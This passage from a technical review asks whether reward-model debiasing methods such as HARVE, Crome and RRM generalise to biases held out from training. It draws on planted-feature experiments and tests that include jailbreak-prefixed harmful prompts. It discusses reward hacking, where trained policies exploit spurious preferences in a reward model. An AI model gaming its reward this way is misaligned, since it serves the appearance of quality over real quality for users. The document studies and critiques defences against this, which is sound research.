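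### Targeted and untargeted patterns

These are the average gold-preference rates over the eight reward models, to the nearest point:

| Patterns | Original | After HARVE | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 62% | 86% | 24 points | 63% |
| Untargeted | 80% | 81% | 1 point | 5% |

The transfer ratio is 1/24, or about 0.04. Almost none of the improvement carried over.

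The text of the HARVE paper differs from its main results table in two places. It gives the average gain on targeted patterns as 21.1 points instead of 24, which would change the ratio only to 0.05. It also reports improvement on the untargeted patterns for all eight reward models, but the table shows declines for three. For a single model, a 1-point change is about seven of roughly 690 pairs, so small rises and falls may both be noise.

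The ranking of methods also depends on which patterns are tested. HARVE was compared with fine-tuning on the same 157 training pairs, mixed with either three or five ordinary preference pairs per hacking pair. On targeted patterns, HARVE beat the better of the two fine-tuned versions on all eight models, by an average of 13.7 points. On untargeted patterns, the 5:1 version of fine-tuning beat HARVE on five of the eight, so a developer who chose a method by its results on targeted patterns would have chosen the weaker one for untargeted patterns on those five models.

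This doesn't show that fine-tuning transfers better, because the 157 pairs used for fine-tuning cover all eight legal patterns, including several that HARVE did not target. The ordinary preference data may also have helped by itself. In *RewardExplainer*, fine-tuning two of the same reward models on general preference data alone raised accuracy on the off-topic patterns from 47% to 69% in one and from 54% to 69% in the other.

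HARVE had an advantage of its own, because its designers tuned its strength separately for each model, whereas fine-tuning used the same learning rate and number of epochs throughout and varied only the mix of data. Fine-tuning also left the reward head frozen. The two methods change different parts of the model, so a developer could use both.

### Did the untargeted patterns have room to improve?

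The untargeted patterns started 18 points higher, so they had fewer errors to remove. Using the share of errors removed accounts for this, but only raises the ratio from 0.04 to 0.08 (5% divided by 63%).

However, a second table in the paper, from an experiment that removed different parts of the target directions, shows a much better result. Removing the full directions raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 16.7 points, from the same 62.0%, and on the untargeted patterns by 2.1 points, from 90.4%. Errors therefore fell by 44% on targeted patterns and 22% on untargeted ones, a ratio of 0.49. All eight models improved on the untargeted patterns.

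The disagreement probably arises because the second table leaves out the five general-purpose patterns. It gives the reward model RM-Mistral a starting rate of 94.0% on untargeted patterns. In *RewardExplainer*'s results for the same model and benchmark, the rate was 47% on the off-topic patterns and 72% on the style patterns, so an average of 94.0% can't include them.

If that is right, the two tables together imply that the general-purpose patterns started at roughly 70% and gained close to nothing. The untargeted patterns as a whole started at an average of 80% and gained 1 point, while the legal patterns among them started at 90% and gained 2. This inference is rough because the edits in the two experiments were not identical. But it suggests that a shortage of errors to correct does not explain the small overall gain, since the patterns with the most room to improve barely improved.

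It also fits the geometry. The untargeted legal patterns resemble the targeted ones in subject, format and sometimes in kind. For example, RM-Mistral's targets included citation inflation but not made-up sources, and both patterns make an answer look better supported than it is. Most ways of grouping patterns into families would put these two together. The general-purpose patterns were further from the targets and more strictly held out, since the researchers used none of them to find directions or choose the strength. So the 0.49 figure is closer to a measure of transfer within a family, and the near-zero figure is closer to a measure of transfer between families.

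### Choosing the worst patterns as targets

The researchers used the training pairs to pick the lowest-scoring patterns as targets, then measured the scores before and after the edit on separate test pairs. A pattern that scored badly on the training pairs by chance would tend to score better on new pairs, but this doesn't inflate the measured gains because both the before and after scores come from the test pairs.

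The targets are the patterns where the reward head most clearly favours the hacked response, which are also where removing a direction can help most. The comparison therefore only shows how edits transfer from a model's worst patterns to its better ones. A developer who has fixed the worst known biases but worries about an equally bad unknown one would need a test that leaves some of the worst patterns untargeted.

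The targets also varied little between models. Missing elements and hedge stripping were targets for all eight, so there are no results for them as untargeted patterns. Citation inflation was a target for seven models, and burden inversion for none. Made-up sources, legalese padding, user-aligned reasoning and safety disclaimers were each targets for two.

A leave-one-bias-out test would take unusually little compute here, because HARVE needs no training, only the activations for 157 pairs and some arithmetic. Withholding each legal pattern in turn would take eight edits per reward model, or 64 in all, before any search over strengths. The results for each pattern would also show whether any patterns conflict. For example, hedge stripping makes an answer sound too certain, while safety disclaimers replace the answer with warnings. An edit that raises a reward model's scores for cautious answers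 might reduce the first bias and worsen the second.

HARVE presents the untargeted patterns mainly as a check that the edit doesn't damage the reward model's judgement elsewhere, not as a test of transfer. By that standard, a gain of 1 point is a good result, though three models got slightly worse. HARVE bases its case for transfer on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

### The gains on RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains correct and incorrect responses to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. A reward model compares every correct version with every incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "Hard" comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. In the three "Easy" ones, the correct response does, and in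 the three "Normal" ones, the styles match.

The HARVE paper tests its edit only on the Hard comparisons. The edit generally preserved or improved accuracy. It raised RM-Mistral's accuracy by 20.65 points, compared with about 3.5 points for the better fine-tuning baseline. The paper concludes that HARVE captures features of reward hacking that generalise to other patterns, even in code and maths.

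One problem with this conclusion is that the researchers used RM-Bench to choose the strength of the edit. The main text describes picking the value that did best on the target patterns "while balancing the performance on RM-Bench", and the paper's trade-off curves plot Hard accuracy against strength for each model. An appendix nevertheless describes the RM-Bench results as out of sample. This is a fairly mild form of the model selection leakage described in the previous section. Preserved accuracy on RM-Bench is therefore close to a selection criterion rather than a finding. The leakage can't explain a gain of 20 points, though, because choosing among a few strengths can't create an effect that none of them has.

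The larger problem is that Hard accuracy can rise for the wrong reason. A reward model that always preferred the plainer response would get every Hard comparison right and every Easy one wrong. The scores that Liu and colleagues published show how much models differ in this respect:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

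SOLAR's accuracy on Hard is twice as high, but it is barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones when their styles match. If HARVE started from the same 34.9% for RM-Mistral, its edit raised Hard accuracy to about 56%. That gain could mean that the model's scores now depend more on content, or only that its preference for elaborate answers is weaker. In the second case, Easy accuracy would have fallen and Normal accuracy would have stayed about the same. Both scores come from the same benchmark and would take almost no work to add.

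Even a smaller bias toward elaborate answers would be useful, but this would be an improvement on one familiar bias, measured in four subject areas, and so would not be evidence of protection against new hacking patterns.

The researchers' own analysis gives some support to the style explanation. They estimated a style direction by comparing long and short gold responses, and its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40. HARVE therefore removes some of the reward for style whenever it removes a hacking pattern. But RM-Mistral, the model with the 20-point gain, had a cosine of only 0.20, one of the lowest of the eight. Removing the style direction alone and testing on all nine RM-Bench comparisons would help settle the question.

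On RewardHackBench, removing only the style part of each hacking direction lowered accuracy on targeted patterns by 0.8 points. Removing only the rest of each direction raised it by 5.3, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. The researchers infer that reward hacking comes from directions that interact, but accuracy can behave like this without any interaction. Suppose a hacked response scores 1 point higher than the correct one, half from style and half from something else. Removing either half leaves the hacked response ahead by 0.5, so the pair is still wrong until both are removed. For a single direction at a strength of 1, the effects of removing the two parts on the average score gap of the fooled pairs add up exactly to the effect of removing the whole direction.

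### Testing an edited reward model in use

A high gold-preference rate shows that a reward model can rank fixed pairs. The HARVE paper lists as a limitation that the edited models were not used for reinforcement learning or to select responses. Overshooting could matter more in those uses than on the benchmark. Fein and colleagues removed directions linked to stated confidence at several strengths, and measured how well the confidence level that a reward model preferred correlated with whether it had the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a strength of 1, then fell to 0.01 at 1.5.

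They also tested their length correction with best-of-N, using 64 candidates per prompt. On general instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction therefore still worked in a realistic use of the reward model, at least for the bias it was built to remove.

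Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy can learn to exploit whatever the correction missed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a policy, listed the behaviours it had used to exploit the reward model, and trained a new reward model on examples of them. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs. When the researchers trained a policy against the new model, the policy's reward kept rising, but its results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, as they had the first time. Most of the exploits in the second run differed from those in the first.

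## How Crome was tested against biases it was not told about

Crome, from Google DeepMind, doesn't need collected examples of hacking patterns, whereas HARVE can't edit a reward model without them. Srivastava and colleagues train a reward model on what makes answers good and expect it to rely less on everything else. They tested it on many features that nobody had labelled as biases during training, although a few of those features entered the training data in another way.

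### Changing one quality, or changing the question

Crome's training starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes of a good answer, then rewrites the existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute.

In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The rejected answer has a table, but its row on greenhouse gases only says where the gases come from. Gemini improves the accuracy by adding that the gases trap heat, and the training label marks the new version as better. Gemini also damages the chosen answer by making it say that the gases "make the sky brighter", and the label marks that version as worse than the original.

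Such rewrites also change things that shouldn't matter. The more accurate answer is longer, for instance, so this pair alone could teach a reward model to like length. To counter this, Crome takes two answers to the same question, puts them under an unrelated one, and labels the result a tie. In the published example, both answers describe the themes of *The Chances*, a play by John Fletcher, and one goes into more detail. The new question is about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial connections. Neither answer is any use, so the reward model should score them equally. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

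$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The paper's full training objective has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would reward a gap instead of penalising it. It is presumably a misprint.)

A reward model could learn these ties and keep its biases by ignoring length only when both answers are irrelevant and rewarding it everywhere else. The researchers say that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant", which would leave a preference for bullet points in place for almost every answer that matters.

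Some of Crome's training pairs vary length and formatting, which also qualifies the claim that Crome knows nothing about spurious features, even though nobody told Gemini to treat either one as a bias. The five attributes in the global warming example are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the chosen answer less concise, Gemini padded it with lines such as "So basically, global warming has many causes", and the padded version was labeled as worse. To damage the format, Gemini removed the table, which is a fair use of format as a quality because the user asked for a table.

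### Safety gains on RewardBench

RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions to the training data, and whose designers tested it with an artificial prefix. These are the results for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B:

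| Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The first version of the paper reported Crome's lead over RRM as up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 in safety. Those figures match a single training run. The table averages three runs, which puts the lead at 5.3 and 12.4 points. Crome's safety gain over ordinary training is smaller, at 9.7 points, because RRM did worse on safety than ordinary training.

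All the models in the table read two responses together and pick the better one. When the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models, which score each response separately, Crome's average lead over RRM fell to 2.0 points. Crome scored 10.9 points higher than RRM on safety and 1.4 points higher on reasoning, but lower on both chat categories.

The RewardBench results don't test Crome on held-out biases, because the benchmark doesn't isolate any particular feature. A reward model can score higher by relying less on style or by knowing more. For safety, the second explanation looks likely. Gemini, which wrote the training examples, scores 86.3% on the safety pairs when used as a judge, almost the same as Crome. When the researchers trained every method on 20,000 questions from the Skywork dataset in a separate experiment, ordinary training reached 88.7% on safety, and Crome's lead over RRM shrank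 from 12.4 points to 1.2. Crome seems to have supplied knowledge about safety that was missing from UltraFeedback. One of the published prompts for damaging an answer is labeled "Non-Safety", which suggests that safety questions had their own prompt.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that Crome does more than copy Gemini, since it beats Gemini on RewardBench by 2.9 points on average. Its lead in reasoning (94.6% against 90.9%) supports this. But the quality of the rewriting still matters a great deal. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the examples, Crome's lead over RRM fell by half, to 2.6 points.

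### Rewrites that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's examples in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, and measures how far a reward model's accuracy drops. Some alterations add quotation marks or typos, and others translate the text into Spanish and back. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original examples lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

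A drop in accuracy is different from a bias, meaning a consistent preference for a feature. Most of the alterations affect both responses, so a reward model that always prefers the longer one will usually still prefer it when both contain typos, and its accuracy won't change. reWordBench therefore mostly measures how stable the rankings are.

The Swap Format alteration comes much closer to a test of bias. In RewardBench's maths examples, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore get these pairs right from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%.

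Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment with both tuned and held-out alterations. They trained a reward model on paraphrases alone and then tested it on everything else. For each response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The penalty pushes the two scores closer together. A comparison model used the same paraphrases as extra training examples, each with the original response's score. The table gives simple averages over RewardBench's four categories.

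| Training | Drop under paraphrase (tuned) | Drop under other alterations (held out) | Accuracy on original examples | Accuracy on altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1 | 16.0 | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 4.3 | 13.2 | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrases with the penalty | 4.3 | 9.9 | 80.2% | 70.6% |

Both methods cut the drop under paraphrase by 39%, so a test on paraphrases alone would have ranked them equal. On the held-out alterations, the extra examples cut the drop by 18%, while the penalty cut it by 38%. The transfer ratios are 0.45 for the extra examples and 0.97 for the penalty.

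The drop in accuracy from original to altered examples can shrink because the model got worse at the originals, so a ratio of 0.97 doesn't necessarily mean that the penalty protects against held-out alterations almost as well as against paraphrases. With the penalty, the average drop over all alterations shrank by 5.9 points, of which 3.7 came from lower accuracy on the original examples and only 2.2 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. For the model trained on extra examples, nearly all of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting may inflate scores on the original benchmark, in which case losing some of that accuracy would do little harm.

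The average also obscures some odd results. In reasoning, the penalty slightly increased the drop under paraphrase, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, but reduced the held-out drop from 21.9 to 16.6. Repeated translation into Spanish and back is a kind of paraphrase, so at least one held-out alteration is the same kind as the tuned one.

### Crome on the altered examples

Because Wu and colleagues had not released their data, Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of the alterations from the published description. Crome's training included none of them. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23, by an average of 9.1 points.

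Three of the alterations account for more than half of Crome's average lead, which falls to 4.1 points without them. Each puts a jailbreak prompt in front of a harmful request to test whether the reward model still prefers the refusal. Crome led by 28 to 51 points on these three, which may have more to do with being better at judging safety than with ignoring irrelevant text.

Crome's median lead across all 23 alterations was 5.6 points, barely more than its 5.3-point lead on the original examples. On a typical alteration, then, Crome did better because it was more accurate to begin with. It was also only slightly less sensitive by the paper's own measure, losing 19.8% of its accuracy when the examples were altered, while RRM lost 21.5%. With the Skywork data, Crome led RRM by 1.8 points on the original examples and 1.9 on the altered ones, so it was barely more robust there.

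Swap Format is the clearest exception. Crome led RRM on it by 24.5 points in the main experiment and by 14 to 25 points across all six comparisons (three base models, each in the pairwise and Bradley-Terry versions). On the original examples, its lead in reasoning was 1 to 10 points. The reasoning score also covers code, so this is only a rough baseline, but general accuracy is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Nobody wrote training pairs specifically about LaTeX boxes and "# Answer" headings. This is probably the best published evidence that Crome can reduce reliance on a feature its designers didn't name, although "format" was sometimes one of Gemini's five attributes.

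One alteration pastes the incorrect program after the correct one, and the correct one after the incorrect one, in a place where the added code never runs. On this test, Crome was 31 points worse than RRM in the main experiment but 20 points better in the pairwise model built on Qwen 2.5 7B. A developer could not have predicted either result from the average.

### Correct answers that are shorter

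Srivastava and colleagues tested length bias separately, on the RewardBench pairs where the correct response is the shorter one. When it was shorter by at least 100 tokens, the ordinarily trained model chose it 63.5% of the time, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. Crome was equally accurate for large and small length differences, while the ordinary model became slightly less accurate as the difference grew.

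This apparently large reduction in length bias is as hard to interpret as HARVE's gain on RM-Bench when pairs with a longer correct response are excluded. A reward model that always preferred the shorter response would score 100%. Many of the short correct responses are probably refusals of harmful requests, and Crome was already much better at those. Length was also not fully held out, because some training pairs marked padded answers as worse.

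The researchers also used the reward model to train a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of its own responses. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote four responses per prompt, and training made the response the reward model scored highest more probable relative to the one it scored lowest. The policy trained with Crome wrote answers only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. With ODIN, a method that learns separate scores for length and quality, the answers were 48% shorter.

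Crome's policy still did better on the main measure of AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference and the score is adjusted for length. It won 59.9% of the time, against 52.4% for the ordinary reward model and 41.5% for ODIN. So Crome led to better answers without making them much shorter. How much of the remaining length is due to policy drift depends on how long the answers were before training.

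### Choosing between kinds of tie

Irrelevant questions are one of several ways to make ties. The researchers also tried paraphrasing an answer and rewriting the worse answer of a pair to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. The table shows the lead over RRM in points.

| Ties used in training | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
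| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question (the version they chose) | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant question and matched content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +11.3 |

(The reWordBench lead for the chosen version is 8.1 here and 9.1 in the main results.)

The whole safety gain remains without any ties, so it came from the pairs that vary quality. The irrelevant-question ties added 1.9 points to the RewardBench average, nearly all from Chat-Hard, a set of conversations whose responses differ subtly. On reWordBench, those ties reduced the lead by 1.1 points.

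That is surprising, because the ties are meant to make the reward model ignore spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues write that every kind of tie improved on training without ties, but paraphrases and matched content did very slightly worse than no ties on RewardBench, and the chosen version did worse than no ties on reWordBench. The matched-content ties fit the ties' purpose better. They present two relevant answers with the same substance and different styles, so a model can't learn them by noticing that both answers are off topic.

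The paper does not describe any separate data for choosing between the five versions. The chosen one has the highest score on RewardBench, which is also the benchmark for the headline result, so the selection probably inflated that result somewhat. The five versions' leads range from 3.3 to 5.4 points, with an average of 4.0, so a choice made on other data would have lowered the headline figure by about 2 points at most. Luck is a minor factor, since Crome's average varied by only about 0.1 points between training runs. On reWordBench, all four alternatives scored higher than the chosen version, so the choice lowered Crome's result there.

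The weight given to the ties is less clear. The main text sets it to 1, but an appendix to the first version says the researchers tuned it on a validation set.

Another ablation replaced Gemini's attributes with five that are usually spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. RewardBench accuracy fell sharply, so the choice of attributes matters. The result doesn't show that Crome beats methods that name biases, because the ablation treated the five features as qualities instead of training the model to ignore them.

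### Harmful requests and maths problems in best-of-N

The remaining tests used reward models to choose among several responses from Gemma 2 9B. With 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt and GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 45.5% of cases, lost in 22.0%, and tied in the rest.

WildGuardTest contains harmful and harmless prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response.

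| Candidates per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome's advantage over ordinary training grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points as the number of candidates increased. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, since rare spurious features are more likely to appear among many candidates. All three methods refused close to 6% of harmless prompts at 32 candidates.

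The table also shows that attacks produced harmful responses more often as the number of candidates rose, whichever reward model was used to choose among them. Between 2 and 32 candidates, the attack success rate rose by 9.3 points with ordinary training and by 7.2 with Crome, an increase about a quarter smaller.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Crome had a small lead at every number of candidates. All the accuracies fell between about 85% and 89%. As with WildGuardTest, the experiment doesn't show which feature, if any, misled the other reward models. Crome may have chosen better solutions because presentation affected its scores less, or because its training pairs had made it better at spotting mistakes.

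### What other methods withheld

Broad claims about debiasing rest on very different kinds of tests. The information-theoretic method was tested on length, sycophancy and formatting, the same features that had been labelled for its training. A test of Ng and colleagues' representation-learning method on held-out biases would have to use the version without a proxy for the spurious factors, since a length proxy already gives the method information about length.

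| Method | Named in training | Tested on | Withheld from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic debiasing | Length, sycophancy, formatting | The same three | No |
| Bias-aware training | The types in JudgeBiasBench | The same types | No |
| HARVE | Three or four hacking patterns per model | Those patterns and the others | Yes, the others |
| Wu and colleagues' penalty | Paraphrases | Paraphrases and other alterations | Yes, the others |
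| Crome | No biases, though some pairs vary length and format | 23 alterations | Yes |
| | | Length | Only partly |

Only HARVE and the paraphrase penalty have both a tuned and a held-out result in the table, and their transfer ratios are 0.04 and 0.97. Much of this difference is probably because HARVE's patterns are specific flaws that a reward model fails to penalise, while many of reWordBench's alterations are forms of noise. Training a reward model to give stable scores may help with many kinds of noise but do little about a steady preference for the wrong feature.

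Crome's main version has no tuned bias, so the ratio can't be calculated for it. The ratio could be calculated for the version with paraphrase ties, because paraphrase is also among the 23 alterations, but this would require that version's results on each alteration, not just the average.

Crome's designers also knew about reWordBench's alterations, which they discuss when explaining why they preferred irrelevant questions to paraphrases. Srivastava and colleagues listed a related limitation in the first version of their paper, saying that Crome's ability to handle entirely new types of spurious feature "remains an empirical question". The later conference version omits this limitation, although none of its added experiments uses a feature that was unknown when Crome was designed.

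## Planting a spurious feature in preference data

Experimenters can create a bias that a debiasing method has not been exposed to. They take ordinary preference data and insert a feature unrelated to quality, more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data will usually learn to reward the feature, so they test whether a debiased one does too. Experimenters also plant biases in judges and in policy training, and use planted biases to measure how many an automatic search can find.

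### The prefix test for RRM

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *RRM*. Their method, the robust reward model (RRM), is one that Crome's designers used as a baseline. It is based on the idea that a response can win because it answers the prompt well or because it has an artifact that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as extra length or a stock phrase. Both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic, so the data never include a response that has the artifact but fails to answer the prompt. If the artifact always accompanies the better answer, no amount of such data can show which of the two made the response win.

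RRM adds pairs that can. Each prompt keeps its own chosen and rejected responses and borrows both responses from two other examples picked at random. The new labels follow two rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if it was the rejected response in the original pair.
- Two borrowed responses tie.

This gives 14 new pairs for each original one. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 of 1,000 chosen responses and in none of the rejected ones. In the original data, the phrase is in only the winner 100 times and in only the loser 0 times. After the full augmentation, leaving out ties, the expected counts are 480 and 380, because borrowed responses still contain the phrase when they lose. When only one response in a pair contains the phrase, that response now wins 56% of the time, down from 100%.

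To choose which new pairs to train on, Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, about a third of them. Among the ties, this kept the pairs where the reward model clearly preferred one irrelevant response to the other. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, later gave a theoretical reason for a similar choice in DPO. Training on a tie has no effect if the two responses already have equal implicit rewards. Under their assumptions, training on the ties with the largest reward gaps is expected to reduce reliance on spurious features the most.

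Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses, then trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on the altered data. They sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma 2 9B, added the phrase to each with probability $p$, and counted how often each reward model's best-of-N choice contained it.

The experimenters added the phrase to candidates at random, so they know how often a reward model should choose a response with it. A model that ignores the phrase, as intended, will do so at the rate $p$. A model that always scores responses with the phrase highest will choose one whenever at least one candidate has it, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

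| Candidates with the phrase | Choices with it if the reward model ignores it | If it always prefers it, N = 8 | If it always prefers it, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | about 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | about 100% |

Natural biases, such as the preference for lists, rarely come with such a clear target.

RRM picked responses containing the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did, with both 8 and 64 candidates. It also did better in a second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues put some chosen responses in bold and added an emoji to the end of others, but they tested only the emoji.

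The phrase was not fully held out, however. RRM's augmentation does not use it, but Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of an artifact when explaining the theory behind the method. It is also close to an ideal case for RRM, because it means the same thing under any prompt. Liu and colleagues do not describe a reward model trained on the unaltered data, which would show how much an ordinary reward model favours the phrase without planting.

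### A keyword that goes with better answers

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested RRM and two other robust methods on a bias that was harder to remove. The planted feature was the word "AI", repeated throughout a response whatever the topic. They planted it by training the language model that wrote the responses, rather than by editing finished preference data. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's answers were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI", while the rest left the word out and told the user to do something harmful without a warning. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

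The helpful answers were the ones with the keyword "AI", so it appeared only in the chosen response in 41.21% of the pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.12%, or about six pairs. The figures were 36.05% and 1.31% when 20 people picked the best and worst responses to 1,000 of the prompts. Nobody altered any labels, and the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two responses had similar content.

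Hahm and colleagues measured the resulting bias with counterfactual pairs for 1,000 new prompts.

| Reward model | Pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% |
| WARM | 96.8% |
| RRM | 62.6% |
| Four existing reward models trained on other data | 12.9% to 30.3% |

All three robust methods still favoured the keyword, and two of them favoured it more than ordinary training did. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation to keep only information that predicts the label, so it is likely to keep a word that predicts the label almost perfectly. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. Since they all learned from the same data, averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

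RRM did best, but its augmentation left the data unbalanced. The keyword appeared only in the winning response in 10.32% of the augmented pairs and only in the losing response in 4.11%, so when just one response contained it, that response still won 72% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues also trained policies with each reward model, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The share of responses with the keyword started at 0.19 and reached at most 0.59 with InfoRM and 0.67 with RRM, but 1.0 with WARM. The two less biased policies also improved less, beating the starting policy 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for WARM.

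In best-of-N, all three methods chose more "AI" responses as the number of candidates grew. This result is weak evidence about the reward models, because the four existing ones also chose more of these responses, despite scoring the keyword lower in counterfactual pairs. The candidates with "AI" were better, so even a perfect reward model would have picked them. The prefix test avoids this problem by adding the phrase to candidates at random.

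### Two planted datasets with the same counts

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that corresponds to the difference between the two experiments. Preference training can come to rely on a spurious feature because the feature is more common in chosen responses, or because differences in the feature correlate with differences in real quality. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help.

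An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A team has 10,000 preference pairs, labelled by a judge who picks the better response 90% of the time. It wants to plant a closing phrase in one response of each of 1,000 pairs, and it can do so in two ways:

- **After labelling:** the team adds the phrase to the chosen response in 740 random pairs and to the rejected response in 260.
- **Before labelling:** the team adds the phrase to the better response in 800 pairs and to the worse one in 200. The judge pays no attention to it. The phrase ends up in the chosen response 720 + 20 = 740 times, and in the rejected response 260 times.

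The counts of chosen and rejected responses are the same. They differ only after splitting the pairs by which response was really better.

| Dataset | Better response has the phrase and wins | Worse response has the phrase and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Planted after labelling | 666 of 692 (96%) | 74 of 308 (24%) |
| Planted before labelling | 720 of 800 (90%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

In pairs without the phrase, the better response wins 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that used only the phrase would give it $\ln(740/260) = 1.05$ points in either dataset. A reward model that also measured quality perfectly would still give the phrase 1.05 points in the first dataset, but none in the second, where the phrase is only a proxy for quality. The phrase's weight in the second dataset therefore depends on how well the reward model measures quality by other means.

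The first dataset is easier to repair because a team can balance the counts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) does something like this by adding pairs with reversed labels until the average style difference between chosen and rejected responses is zero. The paper acknowledges that this does not remove the part of the bias that comes from a correlation between style and content.

Discarding the affected pairs also removes more information about quality when the feature correlates with quality. In the prefix test, 90% of the pairs don't contain the phrase, and a reward model can learn quality from them just as well as from the rest. In Hahm and colleagues' data, the pairs from which the model learns the keyword bias often also contrast a helpful answer with a harmful one. This may be why the policies trained with InfoRM and RRM were less biased but also improved less.

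The keyword doesn't need to be strongly connected with quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the "AI" responses only slightly better than the others, the keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 22.56% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.66%. Selecting from 16 candidates instead of one raised the share of selected responses with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the share did not rise with more candidates.

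### Choosing how to plant a feature

Wang and colleagues, whose method penalises differences in scores between bins, planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." The three designs differ in several ways:

| | "Sure, here is the response:" | "AI" | "Yes, you are right." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the feature in one response only | 10% | 41% | 100% |
| Share of these with it in the chosen response | 100% | 99.7% | 80% |
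| Connection with quality | Only through the label | Strong | Only through the label |
| Is the debiasing method given the feature? | No | No | Yes |

A rare planted feature can still produce a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a substantial format bias. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs with the keyword into ordinary data at rates of 0%, 3% and 5%, and the keyword began to spread at 5%. A team therefore has to check that an ordinary reward model learns the planted bias before testing whether a debiased one avoids it.

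The strength of a planted feature is the share of affected pairs in which it appears in the chosen response. At 80%, a Bradley-Terry model that used only the feature would give it $\ln 4 = 1.39$ points. At 100%, a larger bonus always lowers the loss, so the size of the bias depends on when training stops. Natural biases are usually weaker (Bharadwaj and colleagues found 65.5% for lists), so a planted strength of 60% to 80% is more realistic.

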